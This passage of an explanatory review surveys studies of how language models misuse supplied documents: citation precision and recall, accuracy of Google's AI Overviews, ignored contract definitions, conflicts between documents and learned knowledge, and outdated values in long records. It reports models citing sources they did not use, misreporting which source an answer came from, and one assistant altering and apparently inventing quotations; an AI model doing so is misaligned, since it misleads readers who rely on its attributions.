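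A recall score means little without a precision score, and vice versa. A model could raise its recall to 100 percent by citing all four documents after every claim, but only 6 of the 20 citations would be useful. Precision would fall to 30 percent, and readers would have to search the documents themselves. If the model's only citation were to the report, for the revenue figure, precision would be 100 percent and recall 20 percent.

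### Google's AI Overviews

Google displays an AI Overview above many of its search results. A Gemini model writes this summary from web pages and usually includes links to them. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 searches on trending topics in the United States over 40 days in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 7,583 of these searches, and the median overview had eight links.

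The researchers used a model to break the overviews into 98,020 individual claims and compare each with the text of the cited pages. Two people checked a sample of 100 results and agreed with 98. The model gave each claim one of five labels:

| Label | Percent of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.61 | A cited page confirms that Ryan Coogler won a first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| Vague | 4.36 | The overview gives an end time for the 2026 Oscars, but the page gives that time for 2025 |
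| Ambiguous | 1.39 | Cited pages disagree on whether the film *Good Grief* came out in 2023 or 2024 |
| Incorrect | 2.66 | The overview has the Artemis II spacecraft orbiting the Moon, but a cited page describes a flight around it without entering orbit |
| Omitted | 6.98 | The overview lists AXS as a seller of Coachella tickets, but no cited page mentions AXS |

Together, the last three labels cover the 11.0 percent of claims that lack proper support. "Incorrect" claims are the most likely to be context errors, because a cited page contradicts them. An "omitted" claim could come from learned knowledge or from Google's own data, such as its weather feeds.

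The true rate could be lower than 11 percent. The researchers didn't collect pages from social media and video sites, and many of the unsupported claims were in overviews that cited such pages. If those pages supported all of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Weather pages had also often changed before the researchers saved them, so an overview could look wrong even if it was right when Google displayed it.

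However, the analysis misses claims that link to the wrong page, because it compared each claim with all the pages cited anywhere in the overview, not just those cited for that claim. The Orrin answer would pass this check even though it cites the wrong document for the broker's forecast, because all four documents appear somewhere among its citations.

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and checked the statements in the AI overviews it returned against the pages cited for them. They used a classifier trained to recognize unsupported statements. In a sample of 100 statements, the classifier agreed with people on 81, and most of its mistakes were rejecting supported statements. After correcting for such mistakes, the researchers estimated that only 56.7 percent of the statements with citations were supported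 by a page cited for them. Of all statements, 20.8 percent were factual claims without a citation, so citation recall would be even lower.

In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped its head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave this advice. Among overviews on high-risk questions, where a bad answer could do more harm, 17.6 percent had no citations, compared with 6.4 percent on low-risk questions.

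Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found support for 94.8 percent of claims about health. Part of the gap may come from correct claims with links to the wrong pages, which only Agnoli and colleagues would count as unsupported. The studies also used different checking models and questions. Agnoli and colleagues asked long, conversational questions, while Xu and colleagues used trending searches and had only 74 overviews about health.

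### Why a correct claim can have a wrong citation

Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians and found that accuracy was unrelated to how well the citations supported the statements. This can happen because writing a claim and choosing its citation are partly separate tasks. The model usually chooses the citation after writing the claim, so it only has to pick a document that seems to fit.

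Choosing a citation to fit a finished claim is called post-rationalization. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that writes, from what it learned in training, that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then picks a document to cite. The citation is correct if the document states this fact, even though the model didn't need the document to write the claim. Citing a document that only mentions Berlin would be wrong, although the claim would still be true.

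The paper calls a citation faithful only if the model used the cited document to produce the claim. This is stricter than defining faithfulness as agreement with the supplied material. A reader who only wants to check a fact may not care whether the model used the document, as long as the document supports the claim. It matters more to someone who wants to trace an error, or to find which answers to revise after a publisher withdraws an article.

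Post-rationalization can also make a current source appear to support an outdated claim. In May 2025, after Leo XIV had succeeded the late Pope Francis, ChatGPT told Yle's Swedish-language service that Francis was the current pope. According to the toolkit, the cited source had the correct information. The model may have answered from learned knowledge and then cited a page on the right topic, or it may have misread the page.

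Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites earlier work that found post-rationalization in up to 57 percent of citations. The 57 percent figure is a maximum, so the two estimates are not directly comparable.

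One way to test whether a model used a document is to remove it and ask again. If the claim disappears, the model probably needed the document. If the claim remains, the model may have relied on learned knowledge or found the same fact in another document. Detecting unused citations reliably is still difficult. *Cited but Unused* (2026) presents a detector but describes it as too inaccurate to deploy, even just to flag claims for a person to check.

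A model can also cite the wrong source because it confuses two documents that it did use. To cite documents by number, it must bind each number to the right text, much as it must bind a name to a speaker's words. This could be harder when two documents are similar, although the citation studies above don't test this directly.

### What helps

Training models to give right answers doesn't seem to improve their citations. Khan and Bhuyan compared a model with three search agents that had been further trained from it with rewards for correct answers. The agents post-rationalized about as often as the original model, and one did so slightly more often. Developers who want better citations therefore have to reward and measure them separately.

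Changing when the model adds citations doesn't solve the problem either. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes a 2025 comparison in which people judged citations and found hallucination rates of 41 percent when models cited while writing and 37 percent when they added citations afterwards.

Checking the citations is more promising. *VeriCite* (2025) describes a system that drafts an answer from the retrieved passages and uses a second model to check whether the cited passages support each statement. The system also picks out the useful parts of the passages and attaches citations to them in advance. Across several datasets and models, this improved the citations significantly while keeping the answers about as accurate as those of other methods. However, such a check can't establish that the model used a passage, even when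 the passage supports the claim.

Asking a model to quote the relevant text before answering might help too, but the evidence is indirect. In Du and colleagues' experiments, small models solved more problems when they first copied out the relevant text, but the researchers didn't measure citations. Nandula's models had to supply exact quotations and still gave many wrong answers that passed the quotation check.

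Quotations also need checking. In the EBU study, 12 percent of the answers with direct quotations had significant issues with the accuracy of those quotations. When the BBC asked about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity altered one quotation and apparently made up two others.

A program that checks quotations, as Nandula's did, could also add the citations by linking each quotation to the document where it found it. If the model quoted the broker's forecast, the program would find the sentence in the broker's note and cite the note, so the model couldn't credit the forecast to Orrin's annual report. The method works less well if the same sentence appears in several documents, or if a claim combines facts from more than one document, as with Orrin's corrected profit and its unit.

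## Ignoring a definition that the document gives

Contracts and manuals often give a familiar term a special meaning and state it only once, in a definitions clause or a footnote, as Orrin's report does with "operating profit". A model that misses or ignores the definition will use the term's usual meaning.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, describe a distribution agreement that limits the word "Trademarks" to a list of names in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to tell the manufacturer if anyone uses the Trademarks without permission. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra whether the distributor had to report a confusingly similar name that wasn't on the list. The model answered wrongly when it had only the reporting clause, but correctly once it also had the definition.

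Courts face the same problem. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) quotes the rule that words have their everyday meaning unless the context indicates a technical one. Nothing in the reporting clause itself indicates a technical meaning, so a reader who sees only that clause has no reason to look for a definition.

### With and without the definition

Wu and Xiao used four-option multiple-choice questions whose right answers depend on a local definition. One set uses vocabulary they invented for a trading desk and a restaurant group. The others come from commercial contracts, the glossaries of 35 Reddit communities, and the documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange. GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek Flash answered the questions first without the definition and then with it.

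Only the second condition can reveal context errors. Without the definition, a model lacks information it needs, so a wrong answer is not a context error. The same applies when a search fails to find the definition. Software that retrieved passages from the contracts found the relevant definition for only 29 to 44 percent of questions.

The table gives the percentage of wrong answers before and after the model received the definition in the document's own words:

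| Questions | Model | Without definition | With definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented vocabulary (761) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30.1 | 3.4 |
| Contracts (1,500) | GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.3 | 16.0 |
| Reddit glossaries (851) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.3 | 6.8 |
| Exchange documentation (250) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.8 | 6.0 |

When the invented vocabulary came without definitions, models made more errors on common words with new meanings than on made-up words, probably because they already had a meaning for the common words. DeepSeek got 44 percent of questions wrong when the term was a common word with a new meaning, 25 percent when it was a made-up word, and 15 percent when it was a common word in its usual sense. GPT-6 Astra made fewer errors, but the three kinds of term ranked the same way.

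On this set, the definition corrected 209 of DeepSeek's 229 errors and made 6 right answers wrong. An explanation of the term that DeepSeek wrote from its own knowledge corrected 86 and made 79 right answers wrong, so the information had to come from the document. Some of the improvement may come from matching words, since the right option often shared words with the definition. But on 180 questions without this overlap, accuracy still rose from 62 to 91 percent.

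### Why contracts are harder

In the contracts, the definition corrected only 163 of GPT-5.6 Terra's 320 errors and turned 83 right answers into wrong ones. The 157 remaining errors and the 83 new ones add up to 240 wrong answers with the definition in the context. This total is an upper limit on the context errors in this test.

The true number is probably much lower. A model sorted the 157 remaining errors by likely cause. It attributed 53 to reliance on the usual meaning instead of the definition, 50 to an insufficient definition or a missing relation, and 39 to faulty questions. The rest had another label or none. Wu and Xiao call this analysis inconclusive, and they didn't sort the 83 new errors.

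A model also wrote the questions and the official answers. One of the researchers checked nine contract questions, from a selection that favored disputed cases, and found the official answer well supported in only two. One question was impossible to answer because it depended on an exhibit that had been removed from the published contract.

The sample also has a larger share of hard questions than the full collection. A small open model sorted 6,529 contract questions into five levels of difficulty, and the researchers drew 300 from each. GPT-5.6 Terra's error rate without the definition ranged from 1 percent at the easiest level to 52 percent at the hardest. The researchers estimate that this error rate would be 13.2 percent across the full collection, compared with 21.3 percent in the sample.

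The contract's wording raised accuracy from 77.2 to 98.2 percent on a second set of 671 contract questions, built around the definitions themselves. Models seem to apply a definition well when the question depends on it alone, and less well when they must also work out how it affects another clause, so it would be wrong to conclude that they ignore half of all contract definitions.

Weaker models can ignore even a plain definition. In a test with 1,244 questions written by people, the prompt stated a new meaning for a word. GPT-6 Astra used the new meaning 99.8 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0 percent, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used it only 63.0 percent of the time, and its failures are clear context errors.

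No one knows how often this affects ordinary users. Adding definitions improved scores by at most 0.3 points on one public contract benchmark and at most 1.1 points on another, perhaps because few of the questions depend on exactly what a term covers.

### Why confidence gives no warning

A common way to catch errors is to ask a model the same question several times and distrust answers that vary. Wu and Xiao tried this on the 229 questions about the invented vocabulary that DeepSeek had got wrong without the definition. They sampled ten more answers to each question, with some randomness. For 93 questions, all ten samples repeated the same wrong answer, and for 142, the majority vote was still wrong.

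They also used AUROC to measure how well each warning sign separated wrong answers from right ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. For common words with new meanings, disagreement among the ten answers scored 0.56 and low stated confidence scored 0.46.

Both signs indicate uncertainty, and the model has little reason to be uncertain. It has learned one meaning of the word, that meaning makes sense in the passage, and nothing there contradicts it. The model may be right to be confident about the usual meaning, but its confidence doesn't show whether the document uses another.

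These results concern definitions that the model never received. Confidence may be more useful once the definition is in the context. Jev, a model that reports its own confidence, scored 0.64 on contract questions without a definition and 0.87 with a short explanation based on the contract. But the explanation changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the two scores aren't based on the same set of errors.

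### Editing a document to create a conflict

Redefining a word is one way the context can contradict what a model learned in training. To study such contradictions, researchers usually ask a model a question without a document and record its answer. They then take a document that contains the right answer, replace that answer with a false one, and ask the question again with the edited document. If the model gives the false answer, it has followed the document.

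Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, did this with 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for treating agitation. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. The original document gave 30 mg, and the researchers changed that figure by different amounts:

| Dose in the document (mg) | GPT-4o's answer (mg) |
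|---|---|
| 3 | 20 |
| 12 | 20 |
| 30 (original) | 30 |
| 45 | 45 |
| 300 | 20 |

GPT-4o accepted the correct figure and 45 mg, which was 50 percent too high, but rejected the extreme ones. Across the six models, the further an edited value was from the model's own answer, the less often the model followed it. This protects users more from absurd mistakes than from plausible ones like 45 mg, which a reader would also miss. Even the protection from absurd mistakes isn't reliable, since GPT-4o repeated an edited Olympic speed skating time that was ten times too long.

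When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document was wrong, it followed the document 61 percent of the time. Claude Opus did so 31 percent of the time. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, both models followed the document in about 90 percent of cases.

Models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their own answer. The rate fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject, for every 10-point increase in the probability a model assigned to its own answer.

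All of these models are now old, but newer ones can follow a document even more often. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* used a single false sentence as the document, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 percent. The rate was almost as high for well-known subjects as for obscure ones.

Knowledge had more influence in another version, where the model answered the question before the user presented the false sentence as a new source. Claude gave up its answer 95 percent of the time on obscure subjects but only 72 percent of the time on well-known ones. GPT-5.5's figures were nearly the same. The study measured how well known a subject was by its Wikipedia page views, which are only a rough guide to what a model knows.

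A model's size may also affect how much documents influence its answers. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) measured how far documents shifted the probability that a model would answer "yes". The average shift was 7.5 percentage points for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.7 for one with 70 billion. This doesn't show that the larger model uses documents better, because a small shift is desirable only when the document is wrong.

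### How the wording of the instruction decides the outcome

Instructions had a larger effect than anything else in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*. When instructed to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer almost every time. When instructed to use their own knowledge, with the same document still in the prompt, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 6 percent of the time, Claude 8 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12 percent. The two open models followed this instruction less reliably, as Llama 4 Maverick gave the false answer 51 percent of the time and DeepSeek V3 71 percent.

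Telling a model to trust the document doesn't always work so well. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to rely only on a passage. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage made an absurd claim, such as that a dance party had carved the grooves on a moon of Mars, than when the passage agreed with what the model had learned in training. The instruction may have worked less well because of the test, which used whole passages and had the model write an explanation before choosing among four answers.

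Asking a model to be careful with a passage can backfire. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) compared prompts on 3,629 questions about news events, each with a true passage, a false one and one that lacked the answer. The baseline prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge and give the answer it believed. A second prompt told the model to check that the passage was sufficient, consistent and trustworthy, then answer from it or decline.

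The second prompt made all five models repeat more falsehoods about events that happened before their training ended. GPT-5.1 followed 75 percent of the false passages, up from 43 percent, and o4-mini followed 87 percent, up from 34 percent. For example, o4-mini could name the "America First Caucus" that two members of Congress had tried to form, but after checking a false passage, it called the group the "Freedom First Caucus". With the true passage, it declined to answer.

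A fluent false passage can be sufficient and consistent, so it passes most of these checks. The prompt then makes it the only source for the answer. Lai and Huang used 902 questions about later events to separate the effects of the prompt's check and its priority rule. Giving the passage priority without a check made all five models follow falsehoods more often than in the baseline, and adding the check reduced this. The priority rule therefore seems to cause the increase, although the prompts also differed in other wording.

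A third prompt warned that the passage might be misleading and told the model to put its own knowledge first. On the earlier events, it restored 83 to 99 percent of the right answers that the checking prompt had displaced, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than a percentage point. On later events, which the models knew little about, the warning lowered o4-mini's rate of following false passages only from 82 to 75 percent.

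Asking the model which source it used is a poor check. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) removed the document from a model's stored internal state after the model had answered, or replaced it with another document. The four models could quote the replacement, but none changed its report of where the answer had come from. The models therefore don't produce this report by comparing the answer with the document.

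### Which source should win

Researchers disagree about what a model should do when the context conflicts with what it already knows. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models stay faithful to the context, even if it claims that the moon is made of marshmallows. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a model should reply "unknown" if the text lacks the answer, reply "conflict" if the text contradicts itself, and follow the text if it makes a false claim. Ming and colleagues found that larger models are not necessarily more faithful.

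*To Trust or Not to Trust?* (2024) sets the opposite standard, a correct answer whether or not the context is correct:

score = (accuracy with true contexts + accuracy with false contexts) / 2

Suppose half the contexts are true and half are false, and a model knows 60 percent of the answers without help. If it always follows the context, it gets every question right with true contexts and none with false ones, so it scores 50 percent. If it always ignores the context, it scores 60 percent. The best possible score is 80 percent, because a false context can't help with answers the model doesn't know.

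Each standard suits a different kind of statement. The parties to a contract decide what "Trademarks" means in it, so the usual meaning is no evidence against their definition. But a drug leaflet only reports what dose is safe, and a model that repeats a misprinted dose could hurt someone. *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, by Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, examines this problem using altered evidence from clinical trials.

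Tests that reward only following the text misgrade answers when the text contains a misprint. Suppose Orrin's 2025 report listed the end of its financial year as December 31, 2052. Such a test would give full marks for "2052" and none for "2025". It could also mark down the most useful answer, which is that the report gives 2052, apparently a misprint for 2025.

Tests that reward only the true answer have the opposite fault, because they would penalize a model for following a contract's unusual definition. They may also rule out the most useful answer, which reports a claim and questions it. Lai and Huang's prompts require a final answer without explanation, so a model can't do both. Sun and colleagues include a task that rewards this, in which the model has to give both the passage's claim and the answer it learned in training.

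Model judges add another difficulty because they have learned knowledge of their own. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a passage recommended treating toothache with sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the official answer was yes. A model answered yes and repeated the passage's advice, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. The objection was sensible, but the judge should have marked the answer correct because the test was of reading.

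A model that repeats a misprinted date from Orrin's report makes a context error if another page gives the right date, because it had the information it needed and failed to reconcile the two pages. If only outside knowledge reveals the mistake, the answer is false but faithful to the report. Models may fail to reconcile the pages when the misprint comes first. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models favored the earlier of two conflicting pieces of evidence, although their internal activations showed signs that they had detected the conflict.

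### What helps

For contracts, the most direct remedy is to give the model the definition of every defined term that appears in the retrieved passages. This raised accuracy from 82.1 to 88.2 percent in one of Wu and Xiao's tests, which used 1,200 contract questions. The original wording is safer than a paraphrase. On the Reddit questions, adding the communities' own definitions made 9 right answers wrong, compared with 58 when a model paraphrased the definitions.

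Making a model rely more on its context doesn't make up for a missing definition. Wu and Xiao tried contrastive decoding, which favors words that the context makes more likely. When the context contained only the retrieved passages, this lowered a small open model's accuracy from 74.7 to 71.9 percent. If the definition is present but the model ignores it, repeating it might help. Sun and colleagues found that repeating a passage made models follow it more, without distracting them much when they were supposed to use their own knowledge.

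To handle factual errors in a document, Wu, Wu and Zou compared the probabilities a model assigned to its answers with and without the document, and kept the answer that ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5 to 75.4 percent, but it also rejected correct documents in 8.5 percent of cases, up from 2.1. This method could do harm with a contract, because a model can be very confident in the usual meaning of a word that the contract redefines. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that methods that make models more factual can make them less faithful to their context.

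A single rule about which source to trust is therefore too crude for a packet like Orrin's. A better prompt might tell the model to use the documents' definitions as written, and to report any figure or date that looks wrong and explain why. None of these studies tested such a prompt, but small changes in wording had large effects, which suggests that it would be worth trying.

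## Combining scattered and outdated records wrongly

To work out Orrin's operating margin, a model needs the revenue from the annual report and the profit from the correction. Both numbers are easy to find, and the correction makes clear which profit applies. A model can still use the old profit, or combine the right profit with the wrong revenue.

Everyday records are usually less tidy than this. Friends planning a dinner may change the date and the restaurant several times in a chat without anyone writing down the final plan. Even if a model reads every message correctly, it has to work out which ones still apply.

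### Chats, notes and logs

In *CL-bench Life*, Dou, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 405 tasks about such records. The researchers work at Fudan University and at Tencent, which makes one of the ten models, Hy3 preview. The tasks fall into three categories of equal size:

- communication, which covers private chats, group chats, meetings and online forums
- fragmented information, such as personal notes, lists of headlines and the revision history of a text
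- activity records, such as game logs, bank statements and workout diaries.

Annotators made the tasks by hand, spending about 13 hours on each. They collected records from private or public sources, or wrote new ones, and removed sensitive details. They then wrote a task that could not be solved by finding a single passage, and a rubric of yes-or-no criteria for grading the answer. One task asked for a checklist for a five-day bike trip, based on the user's old notes. One criterion was that the list include a spare tube of the right size, because the notes describe a flat tire the user couldn't fix with the wrong-sized tube they had carried.

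The records average 19,400 tokens, or nearly 50 pages, and contain everything a model needs, so a wrong answer can't be a retrieval failure. GPT-5.1 graded the answers from the rubric alone, without seeing the records. A task counted as solved only if the answer met every criterion, and there were 13 on average. The models solved these percentages of the tasks:

| | All tasks | Communication | Fragmented information | Activity records |
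|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 19.3 | 22.2 | 15.8 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.0 | 21.7 | 16.5 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.9 | 18.8 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Hy3 preview | 15.7 | 17.0 | 15.9 | 14.1 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 15.5 | 19.8 | 12.1 | 14.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13.2 | 15.3 | 11.4 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 12.4 | 13.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 11.9 | 12.8 | 11.9 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.5 | 12.3 | 7.7 | 8.6 |
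| MiniMax M2.5 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Average | 13.8 | 16.2 | 12.0 | 13.1 |

The hardest records were self-tracking data such as workout diaries, where no model solved more than 10.4 percent of the tasks. Length was not the main difficulty, since GPT-5.4 with reasoning on did best on the longest records (above 32,000 tokens). All ten models date from April 2026 or earlier, and several of their makers have since released stronger ones.

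The scores are low partly because the grading is all-or-nothing. If the criteria were independent, a model with an 88 percent chance of meeting each of 13 criteria would meet all of them only 19 percent of the time (0.88¹³ = 0.19). They aren't independent in practice, but many failed answers were mostly right. GPT-5.4 met more than 60 percent of the criteria on about 77 percent of the tasks.

Some criteria also reject reasonable answers. One user asked for three disagreements among forum members who collect shed antlers. GPT-5.4 quoted both sides on whether to walk many miles or search a few good spots thoroughly. The rubric required a different disagreement, between searching methodically and just keeping an eye out, although the user had not asked for any particular one.

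The researchers checked whether the tasks depend on the records by removing them and leaving only the user's final question. GPT-5.4 then solved 1.7 percent of the tasks, down from 19.3 percent with the records, so it needed the records for nearly all the tasks it solved. This test does not show why it failed the other 80 percent when it had the records.

### Ignored and misused context

The failed answers misused the context about twice as often as they ignored part of it. An answer misuses the context if it includes a fact from it but misinterprets that fact or combines it wrongly with others. An answer ignores part of the context if it leaves out a fact it needs. Depending on the model, 76 to 84 percent of failed answers misused the context and 35 to 45 percent ignored part of it.

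The two categories overlap. For GPT-5.4, the shares are 79.7 and 36.0 percent, which add up to 115.7 percent, so at least 15.7 percent of its failed answers contained both errors. Wrong formatting, which also overlaps with these categories, affected 13.2 percent, and 1.5 percent were refusals.

A novelist with about 2,700 lines of notes and planning for a fantasy series asked Claude Opus 4.6 what had changed about the characters, races and places of the East. In the early notes, only humans could be reincarnated, but the novelist later extended this to all sentient races. Claude listed seven changes and overlooked this one. It also wrongly counted additions to a knight's backstory as changes, although they didn't replace anything.

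*CL-bench Life* gives a three-year chat between a tenant and a landlord as a typical case of misuse. The user asked when the landlord's reassurances had proved empty and how the tenants' trust had developed. Gemini 3.1 Pro found that the landlord had promised a new water heater in April 2024 and that the heater broke again in November. It treated this as proof that the landlord had never replaced the heater, though a new one can also break. It then concluded that the tenants no longer trusted the landlord's promises. But late in the chat, the tenants let the landlord into the apartment while they were away and asked for recommendations for their friends. The answer mentions their gifts of wine and chocolate, so the model gave too little weight to some of the evidence it had found against its conclusion.

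Models can make the same mistake with numbers. A user who had lost income gave GPT-5.4 four months of bank statements and asked which spending habit hurt their savings most. The model correctly chose convenience stores, but it counted cash withdrawals from ATMs inside the stores as purchases. Every monthly total was wrong, even compared with the alternative totals the rubric accepted for answers that included those withdrawals.

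Distinguishing ignored facts from misused ones helps in choosing a remedy, because better search can bring in a fact the model ignored but can't correct how the model uses it. However, the distinction is based only on the answer. When a fact is missing from the answer, the model may have found it but wrongly decided that it didn't matter.

Of four specific errors studied in group chats and meetings, models most often confused people's roles, for example by mistaking the person who set up a work channel for the boss when someone else made the final decisions. They also frequently credited words to the wrong person. They relied less often on information that someone had later corrected, but this becomes a much bigger problem when a value changes many times.

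### Values that a later record replaces

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) studied how models handle values that later records have replaced. For example, a patient's chart might give blood pressure as 120, then 128, then 125, and a doctor who asks for the current reading needs the last one. In the test, a model reads a stream of entries such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: plunger" that update each of 46 categories between 3 and 400 times. It then has to give the current value of every category.

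Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates:

accuracy ≈ a − b · log(updates)

Accuracy therefore fell by about the same number of percentage points each time the number of updates doubled, whether from 5 to 10 or from 200 to 400. With few updates, wrong answers were mostly values from just before the final one. With more updates, models returned much older values, and eventually some that had never appeared.

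A longer stream also means more text, so the researchers ran a version that kept the text the same length and changed only the number of categories in the question. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time when asked to report two categories, but less than 5 percent of the time when asked to report all 46, so length alone can't explain the drop in accuracy.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models similar streams of values and asked for either the first or the latest value in a category. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94 percent for both questions. With 300 values per category, accuracy fell to 25 percent for the first value and 3 percent for the latest. In the longer streams, the models did worse on the value closer to the question, whereas people in comparable memory experiments usually remember the newer item better.

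Of the wrong answers about the latest value, 56 percent were earlier values from the same category, and 42 percent gave no value at all. The second group may include incomplete replies, since a model had to list dozens of values at once. The results for OpenAI's o1 also suggest that confusion isn't the only cause. Chattaraj and Raj summarize each model by the area under its accuracy curve,

score = ∫ accuracy d(log₁₀(N + 1)), from N = 3 to 300,

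where N is the number of values per category and a perfect score is about 188. On first values, o1 scored 186.4. On latest values it scored 22.0, which is what a model would get if it were always right with 3 values and always wrong with 10 or more. It would be odd for a model that can name the first of 300 values to be unable to name the last of 10, so something may have gone wrong with its replies or their scoring.

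Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 on first values and 170.3 on latest ones, so not all models have this weakness. The effect of model size is less clear. Wang and Sun found that larger models handled updates better, but in Chattaraj and Raj's sample, size explained only 6 percent of the differences on latest values.

Few documents revise a figure 300 times, and with three values the average model was usually right. But even a single late mention of an old value can lead a model to answer wrongly. *When Context Changes* (2026) uses conversations that change a record and asks for its state after all updates. Moving a mention of the old value closer to the question made a Qwen model give that value more often, by 6.1 percentage points, although the mention was clearly marked as obsolete. The effect differed between models and between kinds of update. In the Qwen model, it came from updates to records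 with several fields, and there was no increase for updates to single values.

Something similar could happen with the Orrin packet if its last document were an email in which Adler apologized for "the 5,100 we first reported". The email would confirm the correction, but it would also put the wrong number right before the user's question.

### Why the latest number isn't always the right one

In the experiments with streams of values, the last value in the text is always the current one. A model can't rely on this with real documents, because software may put Orrin's correction before the annual report in the context. The model has to go by date, not position, but a later date alone isn't enough. The broker's revenue forecast may be newer than the report, but it doesn't replace anything because it is for a different year.

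A correction may also affect numbers it doesn't list. Suppose a slide in the packet gives Orrin's margin as 10.6 percent, calculated from the old profit. The correction doesn't include a new margin, so 10.6 percent is still the latest one in the packet. To answer correctly, a model has to detect that the slide used the old profit and recalculate the margin from the corrected one, which gives 9.8 percent.

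Laws pose this problem on a larger scale, because an amendment often states only which words to replace. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a test by Prior and colleagues (2025) in which models had to produce the current text of a statute from the original and its amendments. They got the text exactly right for 50 percent of single amendments and 21 percent of chains of amendments. Some of the mismatches may have been trivial, but errors can accumulate in a chain because each amendment applies to the result of the one before.

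Agents that search for their own documents may never see a later revision. The US Treasury Bulletins often print a preliminary figure and revise it in a later issue. For example, the December 2013 issue revised the September issue's figures for March, May and June. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) reports that agents often stopped at the first plausible figure, even when told to use the most recently published one. This error is a retrieval failure unless the agent had already read the later issue.

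### Learning new rules from a manual

The benchmark of everyday records followed *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which was by many of the same researchers. *CL-bench* has 1,899 tasks about material that models were unlikely to know from training, such as the laws of an invented country, a new programming language or the manual for a fictional product. Grading was again all-or-nothing. Without the context, a model solved less than 1 percent of the tasks. With it, ten models solved 17.2 percent on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent.

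In one task, a user wanted a drone to urgently deliver hazardous material in gusting wind, and told the model to skip the safety checks with a command that isn't in the manual. Gemini 3 Pro rightly refused to use the command and proposed a safe procedure instead. But it ignored some of the context, and its procedure left out the manual's required command for requesting airspace, as well as the drone's number and destination.

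DeepSeek V3.2 took both tests, which allows a direct comparison of its failed answers:

| Percent of failed answers | CL-bench | CL-bench Life |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored context | 66.1 | 39.1 |
| Misused context | 60.0 | 83.1 |

The model is the same, so the difference must come from the tasks or from how the researchers sorted the errors. The tasks could plausibly explain it, because a manual states its rules openly and a model can easily leave one out of its answer. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced the requirements in CL-bench and found that 71.6 percent were stated outright in the task or the context. A chat or a bank statement contains few rules, and the model has to work out how the entries fit together.

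In CL-bench, models did worse on tasks that required working out a pattern. They solved only about 12 percent of the tasks in which they had to derive a law from experimental data or reason about a simulated world.

Among the models tested on CL-bench, ignoring the context tended to account for a smaller share of failures in those with higher scores, while misusing it accounted for 60 to 66 percent of failures in every model. Dou and colleagues take this to mean that stronger models notice more of the context but still struggle to apply it. However, stronger models have fewer failures overall, so they may also misuse the context less often.

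### Attaching evidence to the wrong image or page

*CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to maps, charts, photographs and scanned reports, with 3,443 tasks. It describes six ways a model can fail: missing the evidence, attaching it to the wrong thing, misusing it, letting learned knowledge override it, noticing the details but not the rule behind them, or answering in the wrong format.

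They call the second type evidence misbinding. The "wrong thing" may be another figure, page, object or answer option. In one task, the model had to find a street sign headed "Zone Leidseplein", add the number on it to 2011, and give China's economic growth in the first quarter of the resulting year. The number on the sign is 14, so the year is 2025 and the answer is 5.4 percent. The model read 102 from a white sign nearby, then carried out the remaining steps correctly, arriving at the year 2113 and finding no growth figure.

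Misbinding and misuse are hard to tell apart. In another task, a model found the right opinion poll chart but reported 33 percent instead of 18, because it took the value from the wrong group or response. Wei and colleagues classify this as misuse, although the model also attached a number to the wrong label. They don't report how often each type of error occurred.
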